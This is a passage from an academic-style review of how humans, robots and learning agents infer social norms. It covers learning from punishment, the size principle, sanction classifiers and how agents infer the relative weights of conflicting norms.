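Two diners can come to disagree in this way even if both reason correctly. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that the waiter is a bully who shouts at 20% of diners whatever they do. Otherwise he is fair and reacts to violations with the probabilities in the earlier example. The first diner thinks there is a 20% chance of a tipping norm, and the second thinks there is a 1% chance. The waiter then shouts at someone who didn't tip. The first diner now thinks there is a 64% chance of a tipping norm and a 31%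 chance that the waiter is a bully. The second diner now puts these chances at 7% and 65%.

If the waiter then shouts at someone who did tip, the first diner's belief in the norm falls back to 26%, and she becomes 90% sure that the waiter is a bully. In Cranefield and colleagues' method, that shout would leave the odds of a tipping norm unchanged, because p_pun is fixed in advance. A learner could do better by estimating p_pun separately for each punisher.

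Radkani and colleagues measured beliefs about how wrong an act was, which are not quite the same as beliefs about whether a norm forbids it. Someone may think daxing is harmless and the authority is unjust, and still know that people who dax lose their jats. The two sides in the fourth experiment might therefore have agreed about which rule was in force.

### Punishers with motives of their own

Cranefield and colleagues' model allows for malicious punishment but assumes it falls at random, whereas real punishers have particular dislikes. If one park keeper hates hats and shouts at three people for wearing them, the learner in the earlier example multiplies the odds of a ban on hats by 20.8³, or about 9,000. It treats the shouts as three independent pieces of evidence, when they reflect one man's opinion. Raising p_pun to 0.2 would reduce the multiplier for each shout from 20.8 to 1.8, but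 the learner would also learn much more slowly from honest punishers.

Cranefield and colleagues suggest using trust to judge whether a punishment is evidence of a norm. The learner would give less weight to punishments from someone who often punishes trustworthy agents, and more to those from someone who punishes untrustworthy ones. This might work if the learner judged trustworthiness by something other than obedience to norms, such as whether agents keep their promises. Otherwise, it would need to know the norms before it could infer them.

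In Savarimuthu and colleagues' park, the punishers begin by enforcing personal norms, which the other agents adopt as norms of the society. Four agents out of 100 can thus create a ban on littering while 46 others are still littering. One can debate whether this ban is a norm of the group or only the preference of four members, but a newcomer who wants to avoid trouble should learn it either way.

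A learner could also consider what the punisher had at stake. *The source of punishment matters* reports two experiments in which people learned that someone had been punished for sharing unfairly. They believed more strongly that others share, and approve of sharing, when the punisher was an uninvolved third party than when it was the victim. They also shared more themselves. The victim has an obvious personal reason for anger, so that anger is weaker evidence of a general rule. The article also cites earlier work in which third-party punishment stopped communicating a norm when the third party profited from punishing.

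Punishment can also be misleading evidence of a norm. The Prisoner's Dilemma players sometimes punished partners who had cooperated, and a learner that took this at face value would infer that cooperation was forbidden. Some players punished betrayal after betraying their partner themselves, but their sanctions still correctly indicated a norm against betrayal, so a learner shouldn't ignore punishers just because they break the rule too.

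Punishers may also anticipate what observers will think of them. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* includes this in its model of the decision to punish. A waiter who wants to seem generous might not criticize a non-tipper in front of a full restaurant, even though the norm exists. If so, the lack of a sanction is weaker evidence against the norm when many people are watching.

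### Language models and other people's sanctions

Li and colleagues removed all these difficulties in NormGym, where red crosses mark every violation and nothing else, so q is 1 and p_pun is 0. One cross proves that a norm exists, and one unmarked violation of a candidate norm refutes it. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol held on to its false rule about keeping a distance until it received a cross itself.

People apparently make better use of what happens to others than models do. Most human participants in the same environment said they relied mainly on watching other agents, or equally on watching and on their own violations. Human participants succeeded in 88% of episodes, compared with 55.3% for the best model, but the human figure counts only the best performance on each norm, so typical participants probably did worse.

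In Wynn and colleagues' community, members sanction a newcomer by refusing to share their answers. One design gives a language model the members' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones, and asks it how they differ. Newcomers that attended to sanctions copied harmless habits less, but still copied some. The researchers suggest that future systems consider whether the community would still have rejected a message if it had lacked a particular feature. A newcomer could test this by leaving out one feature at a time, though the others will refuse to answer whenever it leaves out the one the community requires.

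## Learning what counts as a violation from labelled examples

A newcomer can learn from a label which act was wrong, but not how far the rule extends. Suppose a conductor tells a passenger in a quiet carriage that phoning is against the rules. The rule may ban only phone calls, all noise, or anything that annoys other people, and it may apply to everyone or only to some passengers.

### The size principle

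Suppose a narrow rule bans five kinds of noise, such as phoning, singing and playing music, and a broader rule bans these and five other annoyances, such as eating smelly food. The conductor gives three examples of violations, and all three are noises. If he picks them at random from what the rule bans, each has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one, so the three together are 2³ = 8 times as likely under the narrow rule.

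In general, if a rule h covers |h| kinds of act, the probability of n examples D is

p(D | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h covers them all, and 0 if it doesn't.

This is the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn the meanings of words. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, apply it to moral rules to explain how someone can learn a rule's limits even if nobody lists what the rule allows. May (2023) illustrates the reasoning with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks one die from a set of dice with 6 to 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below 6. A ten-sided die could have produced these rolls, but they are about 460 times as likely with a six-sided die.

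Nichols uses the size principle to explain why people usually take a rule to forbid doing something but not allowing others to do it. "Don't steal" could mean only that you mustn't steal, or also that you must stop others from stealing. As May recounts, parents mostly correct children for what the children themselves do. These examples fit both readings, so the principle favours the narrower one.

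### When examples don't favour the narrow rule

The 8 to 1 ratio depends on how the conductor came to give those examples. If he sits behind a closed door, he can hear phone calls but can't smell anyone's lunch. He will then complain only about noise, whichever rule he is enforcing, so his complaints don't favour the narrow rule.

Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, distinguish two assumptions a learner can make. Under strong sampling, someone draws the examples from the rule's scope, and the size principle holds. Under weak sampling, the examples arise without regard to the rule, and someone then labels them. For instance, passengers may do as they please while the conductor comments on each act. A phone call is equally likely to come up under the narrow rule or the broad one, so labelling it a violation doesn't help the learner choose between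 them. An act that the conductor sees and accepts does help. If he watches someone eat a fish sandwich and says it's fine, the learner can rule out the broad rule.

Navarro and colleagues also allow for a mixture, in which each example has a probability θ of being strongly sampled:

p(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| if h covers x, and 0 if it doesn't.

Here |X| is the number of possible kinds of act. If |X| is 20, the three noises favour the narrow rule by 4.6 to 1 when θ is 0.5, but by only 1.7 to 1 when θ is 0.1. In two experiments on simple generalisation tasks, most people's answers fitted some mixture of this kind, though θ varied a lot from person to person.

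People's inferences from examples also depend on whether they think someone chose the examples to be helpful. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) found that learning that one thing lacks a property can make people more willing to extend the property to other things when they think a helpful communicator chose the facts. The effect disappears when they think the facts came at random from the environment.

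This matters for Nichols's account of doing and allowing. A five-year-old has many chances to take a biscuit but few to prevent a theft. If parents just react to what the child does, nearly all their corrections will concern the child's own acts, even if the rule also forbids allowing. The size principle would then give too much support to the narrow reading. May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and unwashed dishes, so children must somehow learn broad rules too.

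The size principle can't fully explain how people infer a rule's scope. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for people to infer that the rule forbade only causing that outcome, not allowing it. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned from earlier rules what to expect of new ones. Someone who has found that nine rules in ten forbid only causing an outcome would start with odds of 9 to 1 for the narrow rule, and one example would raise them to 18 to 1.

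### Whom the rule applies to

A learner can use the same principle to work out who a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir tested this on 480 adults in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023). Most of them saw a picture of an island with about 100 inhabitants of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and described each as breaking a rule. Participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too. They then did the same task with hats.

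The researchers varied the size of the group the violators belonged to. If this group makes up 20% of the island and the rule applies to everyone, the chance that four randomly chosen violators would all belong to it is 0.16%. If it makes up 80%, the chance is 41%. A learner who starts with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone should therefore favour the group rule much more strongly when the group is small.

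| Violators' group as a share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction from the size principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The adults' answers changed with group size in the right direction. Partington and colleagues argue that this counts against the view that people automatically treat a group's norms as applying only to its members. Both groups dressed alike in every condition, so an automatic bias wouldn't explain the change.

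But the answers changed much less than the model predicts. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior expectation that rules apply to everyone, but no single prior fits the figures. The starting odds in favour of a general rule would have to be about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition and 2 to 1 in the 80% condition, and participants had no reason to start with such different expectations.

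Navarro and colleagues' mixture fits better. A learner with no initial preference and a θ of 0.065 would apply the rule to the other group 28%, 44% and 48% of the time. This is only a rough fit to three numbers. Some participants may also have been guessing, since 8% to 17% of answers didn't apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the violators' own group. Participants may also have had a real preference for general rules. When the island had only one group, so the examples couldn't favour either kind of rule, they extended the rule to outsiders about 71% of the time.

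The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in 24% of usable trials when the violators came from the small group and 55% when they came from the large one. Five- and six-year-olds did so about 60% of the time in both conditions.

### A robot that learns whose things it may touch

A learner that also receives examples of allowed acts doesn't have to rely on the size principle. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built such a learner for Baxter, a robot with two arms. It stores rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that it must not throw away anything that somebody owns. It assumes that whatever no rule forbids is allowed, and it revises its rules as people correct it:

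1. If someone forbids an action that the rules allow, the robot considers a ban on doing it to any object. It then tries adding conditions, such as the object's colour or owner, so that the ban still covers the new example but covers as few allowed examples as possible.
2. If someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot looks for a narrower version of that rule that covers the allowed object and as few forbidden ones as possible. It then subtracts this part from the rule.
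3. If someone states a prohibition directly, the robot adds conditions if earlier examples contradict it, but never makes it broader. "Don't touch my stuff" may mean "while I'm using it", but hardly ever means "don't touch anyone's stuff".
4. If someone states a general permission, the robot narrows it to avoid the known forbidden examples, then subtracts it from the existing rules.

It makes a change only if the resulting rule misclassifies few enough examples.

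The robot learns in the opposite direction from the size principle. Suppose Xuan forbids the robot to pick up three blocks, all of them Xuan's. A ban on picking up anything fits these examples, so the robot has no reason to narrow it. To discover that ownership matters, the robot needs an allowed example, such as a block that nobody owns. In a demonstration, the robot was given three forbidden blocks and one allowed block as examples, and it learned to leave owned blocks alone.

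The robot often doesn't know who owns what. It guesses from an object's position, its colour and when each person last handled it, and it can also reason backwards from a prohibition:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a learner assigns a 30% probability to a cup having an owner, and somebody stops it from throwing the cup away. If its only relevant rule protects owned things, it infers that the cup has an owner. If another rule protects breakable things and the cup has a 50% chance of being breakable, the probability that the cup has an owner rises only to 46%.

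But the prohibition could also mean that the robot's rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues use a heuristic to decide. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot tries to learn new ones. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to estimate the rules and ownership together using Bayes' rule, but they had no principled way to choose a prior over rules.

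They tested the learner in a simulation with 20 blocks and three people, each of whom owned five. There were three rules, which protected all owned blocks from being thrown away, one person's blocks from being picked up and red blocks from being collected. The table gives the accuracy of the learned rules:

| Share of blocks with known permissions | Ownership certain | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
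| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Tan and colleagues compare these figures with the 58.3% accuracy of a robot that assumes everything is allowed. Always giving the most common answer for each action is a harder baseline to beat. It would be right 75% of the time, because throwing something away is usually forbidden and the other two actions are usually allowed. By that standard, the robot learned very little from a quarter of the permissions. With half of them and certain ownership, it did well, and the rules it wrote generally meant much the same as the real ones. With less information or uncertain ownership, its rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones.

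In another test, the robot had to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, and people corrected its mistakes as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. But a robot that threw nothing away would have made only five, because only five blocks had no owner. The robot did learn from the corrections, and by the end its rules classified 87.7% of cases correctly.

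Written rules let the robot give a reason when it refuses a request, but its beliefs are easy to manipulate. In one demonstration, it refused to throw away an object that it believed belonged to Xuan. A second person then claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the command, and the robot obeyed. It also learns only norms for its own actions and can't represent norms about time, such as those for borrowing.

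### Classifiers trained on public sanctions

Some agents learn norms without representing them as explicit rules. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give each agent a neural network classifier that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view. Agents punish by firing a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards also deducts 10 points from the target's score. Whenever one agent could fire at another, the system records what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains its own classifier on all the agents' records, treating each decision not to fire as approval.

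Firing is rare, so the researchers give the two kinds of example equal total weight in training. The classifier therefore predicts disapproval if the image is more typical of moments when agents fire than of moments when they don't (a likelihood ratio above 1). It doesn't estimate how often an act leads to punishment. Suppose agents fire at 1% of opportunities overall but 2% when the target is grey. A well-trained classifier will give a grey target a score of about 0.67 and class it as disapproved, although 98% of the time nobody fires at it.

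Each agent receives a bonus for firing when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty, normally twice as large, for firing when it doesn't. So the agents learn the group's norms and create them at the same time. At the start there are no norms, and the labels come from agents firing more or less at random. If they happen to fire at one kind of behaviour slightly more than at others, the classifiers learn the difference and the bonuses magnify it.

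In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents like red best and half like green best. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so one that eats without planting is usually grey.

On average over 20 runs, the most common colour came to make up more than half of the berries. The agents also earned more in total than agents without classifiers, even after subtracting what they lost through punishments. They fired about as often as those agents, so the improvement must have come from when they fired. Yet some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that groups of learners can also reach useless norms without any punishment, but here the group punishes anyone who tries to switch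 to a better colour.

The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. In a second game, where agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, they let training continue, and the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something, the classifiers receive no further examples of it and no longer classify it as a violation. Savarimuthu and colleagues' learner forgot the litter ban in much the same way. Freezing the classifiers prevents this, but it also keeps them from learning that the group's norms have changed.

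Groups did better when their classifiers learned from shared public records than when each classifier learned only from the punishments its own agent saw. Both kinds of group did better than groups without classifiers.

A researcher can give a trained classifier any image and check whether it predicts punishment, but the prediction doesn't reveal the rule. "Punish grey agents" and "punish agents that eat without planting" lead to the same predictions as long as those agents are grey. To distinguish the two rules, the researcher would have to colour a hard-working agent grey and check whether the prediction changes. The agents also fire at each other to compete for food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early pattern may have been as simple as firing at a rival near a berry, which would hardly count as a norm. And since the classifier receives only one image, it can't learn a rule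 about past behaviour unless that behaviour leaves a visible trace.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norms in advance and studied how agents learn to follow and enforce them. Eight agents at a time look for berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act, after which later berries are worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to learn which berry harmed it.

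The researchers compared three sets of rules: one with no taboos, one in which pink berries were taboo, and one in which a harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, and only the other agents can see this mark. Any agent can punish another, and the punished agent loses 35 points. The punisher gains 15 points if the target is marked and loses 20 if it isn't.

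Agents avoided the poison better when it was taboo, because punishment comes much sooner than the poison's effect. Adding the pointless taboo raised the group's total earnings further. Köster and colleagues explain that punishing is a skill agents can use for any taboo, but they have to learn to avoid each berry separately. A second taboo produces more marked agents, so everyone gets more practice at punishing. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports the better outcomes in the middle stages of learning, so the advantage may be temporary.

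Enforcement has to come first because of the payoffs. An agent gains 4 points by eating a harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if punished, so the berry is worth eating until the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%. If the other agents are still bad at aiming, it has little reason to obey the taboo.

These agents have learned to shoot at marked agents and to avoid certain berries, but the two skills may be largely unrelated. An agent can use the mark alone to identify which agents it will be rewarded for punishing, so it can enforce a taboo well without having learned which berry is forbidden. An agent that avoids pink berries may have learned that they are poisonous or only that eating them is punished. One could find out which by removing the other agents' ability to punish and seeing whether it starts eating pink berries.

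The result supports a claim about how agents learn norms, but it does not provide a method for inferring them. An observer inferring the community's norms from its behaviour would find two taboos that agents enforce in the same way, and could not tell from the punishments that only one protects anyone's health.

### Labels from models trained on text

People can't label every act, so researchers have also tried to get labels from models trained on text. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes work by Nahian and colleagues that uses a "normative prior", a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, such as those in children's stories. The model's output then steers another agent's reinforcement learning towards acceptable behaviour.

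The article warns that the text may contain outdated norms. Even stories from ten years ago can reflect ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion, and a robot that learned from them could help perpetuate those ideas. Local norms are also a problem, because a model may learn from text that people dislike noise in libraries but can't learn a particular café's arbitrary rule, as in NormGym, without evidence from that café.

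Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether such a judge is useful. Suppose that 2% of acts are violations and the judge classifies 90% of violations and 90% of harmless acts correctly. Only about 16% of the acts it flags are violations. A judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would miss every violation.

False labels can particularly mislead a learner that uses the size principle. In the quiet carriage, a single false report that eating smelly food is a violation would rule out the narrow rule. A learner can avoid this by allowing for mistakes. If it assumes that 10% of labels are wrong and that these fall at random on any of the 20 kinds of act, three examples of noise favour the narrow rule by 7.4 to 1. The false report then shifts the odds to 2.6 to 1 in favour of the broad rule, and two more examples of noise make the narrow rule more likely again.

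## Inferring which norm takes priority from how conflicts are resolved

A learner can infer a group's norms correctly and still not know what to do when they conflict. Suppose a robot has learned not to interrupt phone calls and not to let people get hurt. Someone talking on the phone may walk at any moment into a room with broken glass on the floor. To decide whether to interrupt, the robot needs to know how much each norm matters compared with the other, and people's behaviour reveals this only when they have to give up one thing for another.

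Conflicts also make the norms themselves harder to infer. Kasenberg (2018) points out in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that observed behaviour may be a compromise between inconsistent norms. If someone interrupts a call to warn about the glass, a learner that expects perfect compliance will conclude that interrupting calls is allowed.

### How an agent with weighted norms chooses

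To infer priorities from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how priorities affect it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm φᵢ a positive weight wᵢ. The agent then chooses the policy with the lowest expected value of

Σᵢ wᵢ · Viol(τ, φᵢ)

where Viol is the violation cost of the trajectory τ, as in their search for formulas. The agent can again skip steps at a price, but it now decides separately for each norm, and skipping a step for norm i costs wᵢ.

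They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97, and the penalty for damage is 200, so the robot waits. In another, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot has no way to warn anyone. It vacuums up the glass despite the damage, because the penalty for leaving the glass for even one step would be at least 5,001.

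When the robot can warn the person, it interrupts their phone call and then leaves the glass where it is. The total penalty is about 104, with 4 for the likely interruption and 100 for a floor that stays dirty forever. The robot behaves sensibly in each case, though the researchers chose the weights themselves.

An observer who didn't know the weights could learn only a little about them. The puddle shows that avoiding damage matters at least three times as much as a clean floor, and the phone call raises that minimum to about 100 times. These scenarios set no upper limit, because the robot would do the same in all of them if the weight on damage were 2,000 instead of 200.

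### From choices back to weights

In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz reversed the problem in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*. The learner has a set of trajectories and a list of norms written in LTL, and it computes a weight for each norm. As Kasenberg describes it, the algorithm looks for weights whose optimal policy π_w is as close as possible to the observed policy π_o. It measures closeness by KL divergence, which for a single state is usually

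D = Σ_a π_o(a) ln(π_o(a) / π_w(a))

Suppose the demonstrator interrupted a call on eight of ten comparable occasions. Weights that predict an interruption 80% of the time give a divergence of 0, and weights that predict one 50% of the time give a divergence of 0.19. Because both policies also depend on the automaton states, the learner can account for which norms the demonstrator has already broken.

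The algorithm combines two standard techniques, fixed-point iteration and gradient descent. Fixed-point iteration repeats an update, such as the Bellman update for expected costs, until the result stops changing. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the divergence fastest.

Gradient descent has trouble if the demonstrator is modeled as strictly optimal. The optimal policy usually stays the same as the weights change, then switches suddenly when they cross a threshold, so the gradient is usually zero. The divergence is also infinite if the demonstrator ever takes an action that the optimal policy never takes. Modeling the demonstrator as noisily rational avoids both problems, because every action has a nonzero probability and the probabilities change smoothly with the weights. But doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions,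 so the learner can recover the ratios between weights but not their absolute size.

Inferring weights also takes a lot of computation. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that even finding the best policy for known weights takes time exponential in the number of norms. Scheutz and Little's supermarket has 437 squares and twelve norms. If the automaton for each norm has two states, there are up to 437 × 2¹², or about 1.8 million, combined states, not counting the contents of baskets. A learner that infers weights has to solve a problem of this size each time it tries new weights.

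### Two doors and two guards

Suppose a building has two norms: somebody must always guard the front door (A), and somebody must always guard the back door (B). A parcel arrives, and the supervisor has to send one of the two guards to collect it. The front-door guard would be away for three minutes and the back-door guard for two. The supervisor sends the front-door guard. If she minimises weighted violations, and discounting is negligible over a few minutes, then

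3w_A < 2w_B, so w_A / w_B < 2/3.

The next day, the front-door guard would be away for four minutes and the back-door guard for only one. This time she sends the back-door guard, so

w_B < 4w_A, so w_A / w_B > 1/4.

Together, the two choices place the ratio between 0.25 and 0.67. If she also had to choose between eleven minutes without a guard at the front and five at the back, her decision would show whether the ratio is above or below 5/11 (about 0.45), which would cut the range roughly in half.

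These limits are firm only if the supervisor never makes mistakes. Suppose she is noisily rational with β = 1, and w_B is 1. The probability that she sends the front-door guard on the first day is 0.62 if w_A is 0.5 and 0.27 if w_A is 1. That choice is therefore only 2.3 times as likely if w_A is 0.5 as if it is 1. With β = 5, it would be about 138 times as likely.

If a third guard is free to collect the parcel, the supervisor will send him regardless of the weights, so the learner finds out nothing about them. It also learns nothing if one option is worse on both counts, such as leaving both doors for three minutes rather than just the front door.

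Kasenberg defines a norm conflict as a situation in which the agent has no chance of obeying all its norms. This definition is too narrow for inferring weights, because choices between risks also reveal priorities. Suppose one errand has a 30% chance of leaving the front door unguarded for a minute, and another has a 20% chance of leaving the back door unguarded for a minute. The supervisor may violate neither norm, whichever errand she chooses. But if she chooses the first, then 0.3w_A < 0.2w_B, so w_A/w_B is again below two thirds.

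The learner must also know how much the demonstrator discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a floor that stays dirty forever gives the vacuum robot a total penalty of 100. With 0.995 the penalty is 200, and the robot vacuums up the glass instead of warning the person and leaving it. A learner that saw this and assumed a factor of 0.99 would conclude that the robot gives damage about half the weight it really does. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. They use discounting to keep the total penalty finite, and note that using the average penalty per step would give temporary violations no weight.

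### Weights and strict rankings

A group might rank its norms strictly instead of weighting them, so that preventing violations of a lower norm, however many, never justifies violating a higher one. The supervisor's two choices are inconsistent with any strict ranking, because on the first day she left the front door unguarded to keep the back door guarded, and on the second she did the opposite. Behaviour can thus rule out a strict ranking, at least if the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

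How someone resolves conflicts between norms can't establish that they rank one norm strictly above another. A supervisor who leaves the front door unguarded for 300 minutes to avoid leaving the back door unguarded for one may have a strict ranking, or the back door may matter 1,000 times as much to her. In any model with finitely many states and actions, every strict ranking has some set of finite weights that leads to the same choices.

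Discounting makes large weights look even more like strict rankings. With a discount factor of 0.99, violating a norm forever is only 100 times as bad as violating it for one step now. The vacuum robot, for which damage matters 200 times as much as a clean floor, therefore won't accept certain damage now even to keep the floor clean forever. But it would accept a 1% chance of damage (an expected penalty of 2) to avoid three steps with a dirty floor (a penalty of about 3). If it ranked damage strictly above dirt, it would refuse that risk. Small risks to an important norm are therefore a better test for a strict ranking than large sacrifices of a less important one.

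Kasenberg and Scheutz discuss strictly ranking classes of norms and using weights within each class. Their robot uses only weights, and they leave strict rankings to future work.

### A low weight or an exception

Inverse norm conflict resolution takes the list of norms as an input, so the weights it infers can be wrong if the list is wrong. Suppose the supervisor avoids sending the back-door guard partly because the guard has a bad knee. A learner that doesn't know about a norm of sparing injured colleagues will overestimate how much the supervisor cares about keeping the back door guarded.

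A similar ambiguity arises when someone interrupts a phone call to warn of broken glass. The norm against interrupting may have a low weight, or it may have an exception for emergencies. The learner can look at how the person interrupts. If the norm still applies but has a low weight, the person will interrupt as briefly as possible. If there is an exception, the norm gives the person no reason to be brief. Kasenberg proposed combining norm inference with weight inference, so that a learner could infer several norms and their weights together. Such a learner would face this ambiguity constantly, because it could explain almost any violation by either lowering a weight or adding an exception.

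### Asking which outcome is better

Useful conflicts may be rare in ordinary life, but a learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for them. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine demonstrations with questions. Their method first uses IRL to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator or group. It then learns how to weight these rewards by showing a judge two trajectories at a time and asking which is better. If r(τ) is the list of rewards that trajectory τ earns, the model assumes that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

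exp(w · r(τ₁)) / (exp(w · r(τ₁)) + exp(w · r(τ₂)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. After each answer, the learner updates a probability distribution over the weights w and trains its agent on the average weights. It takes trajectories from the agent's own practice and picks a pair for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining possibilities. In the two-door example, it would ask about a pair such as eleven minutes at the front door and five at the back.

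In one test, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning building and spend time at a fire extinguisher. The reward for using the extinguisher was known, and the learner inferred the reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. A simulated judge always preferred the trajectory that saved more people and considered the fire only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher.

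The judge had a strict ranking, but the learner could represent only weights. This did no harm because the episode was short. If one person is worth more than 75 steps at the extinguisher, the weights lead to the same choices as the ranking.

Peschl and colleagues compared their method with one that learns a single reward function directly from comparisons. With 1,000 questions, that method saved nearly as many people (5.62) but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. Their own method had an advantage because it also used the demonstrations and the known reward. Still, a learner plausibly needs fewer questions if it has already learned the norms and only has to weigh them.

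A second test had a real conflict between demonstrators. One helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided breaking vases. The agent also had to deliver packages. For most of the priorities the researchers tried, 25 questions were enough for the agent to divide its effort among delivering, helping and cleaning in nearly the proportions the judge wanted. It broke more vases when deliveries had a high priority, because the reward for deliveries did not depend on whether vases broke.

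The researchers then removed the deliveries and had the judge always prefer the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer vases, because both demonstrators had avoided breaking them and so no mixture of the two learned rewards favoured it. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious judges, which it is as long as all the demonstrators behave well. But it also means the judge can't correct a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

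Choosing the questions well mattered. When the learner picked its questions at random, its agent matched the judge's priorities less closely after 50 questions than after 25. The error rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random. Even with 30% random answers, though, well-chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. All the demonstrators and judges were simulated, and real people's mistakes are likely to be harder for the learner to handle than random answers.

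The method also needs a single judge to decide the trade-off. The demonstrations may come from several groups, but the priorities come from whoever answers the questions. If half a community thinks the front door matters more and the other half thinks the back door does, the members share both norms but have no common priority.

Comparisons can also be used to learn the norms themselves, not just their weights. *Learning a Robot's Social Obligations from Comparisons of Observed Behavior* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses them to learn a robot's obligations.

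### When people don't add up costs

Weights between norms don't determine when a personal goal can outweigh a norm. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's model, the agent pursues its goals only as far as it can without adding to its violations, so a driver would never speed just because she was late. Glazier and colleagues, whose method learns a penalty for each violation, also studied how an agent should combine its goals with the constraints it has learned.

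One way to model an agent that balances its goal against constraints is to take a weighted average of two probabilities for each action: how likely the agent would be to choose it if it cared only about the goal, and how likely if it also respected the constraints. Glazier and colleagues prove that this can't reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option over two extremes. In their example, the goal alone gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constraints give them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With any weights, the middle action averages 1/3 and at least one of the others averages 1/3 or more, so the middle action is never the single most likely choice.

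They instead use a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory, in which a person's attention switches at random between the goal and the constraints. At each moment, options gain or lose support depending on how they compare on whatever the person is attending to, and similar options suppress each other. With suitable settings, the model selects the compromise.

This proof covers averaging probabilities, but a learner that adds up weighted costs can sometimes explain a compromise. Suppose a driver can speed for ten minutes and arrive on time, keep to the limit and arrive ten minutes late, or speed for four minutes and arrive four minutes late. If each minute of speeding or lateness has a cost of 1, the totals are 10, 10 and 8, so she compromises. If the compromise instead involved six minutes of each, its total would be 12, and no weights would make it the lowest-cost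 option. If people choose it anyway, a learner that assumes weighted costs can't explain the choice and may treat it as noise.

In simulated grid worlds, an agent that used the psychological model took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than one that used weighted averages. This doesn't show that its trade-offs resemble people's, because the demonstrations came from an optimal simulated agent. The researchers also tried a range of relative weights for the goal and the constraints instead of inferring the weights from the demonstrations.

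### Rules for settling conflicts

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 take their priorities from designers or general rules, not from behaviour. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that derives its obligations from rules with exceptions and uses a priority mechanism when it can't fulfil every obligation. In one example, it has to rescue someone from the water without pushing another person off a bridge. AIhub describes the Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts framework, in which each norm is a separate objective for a reinforcement learner.

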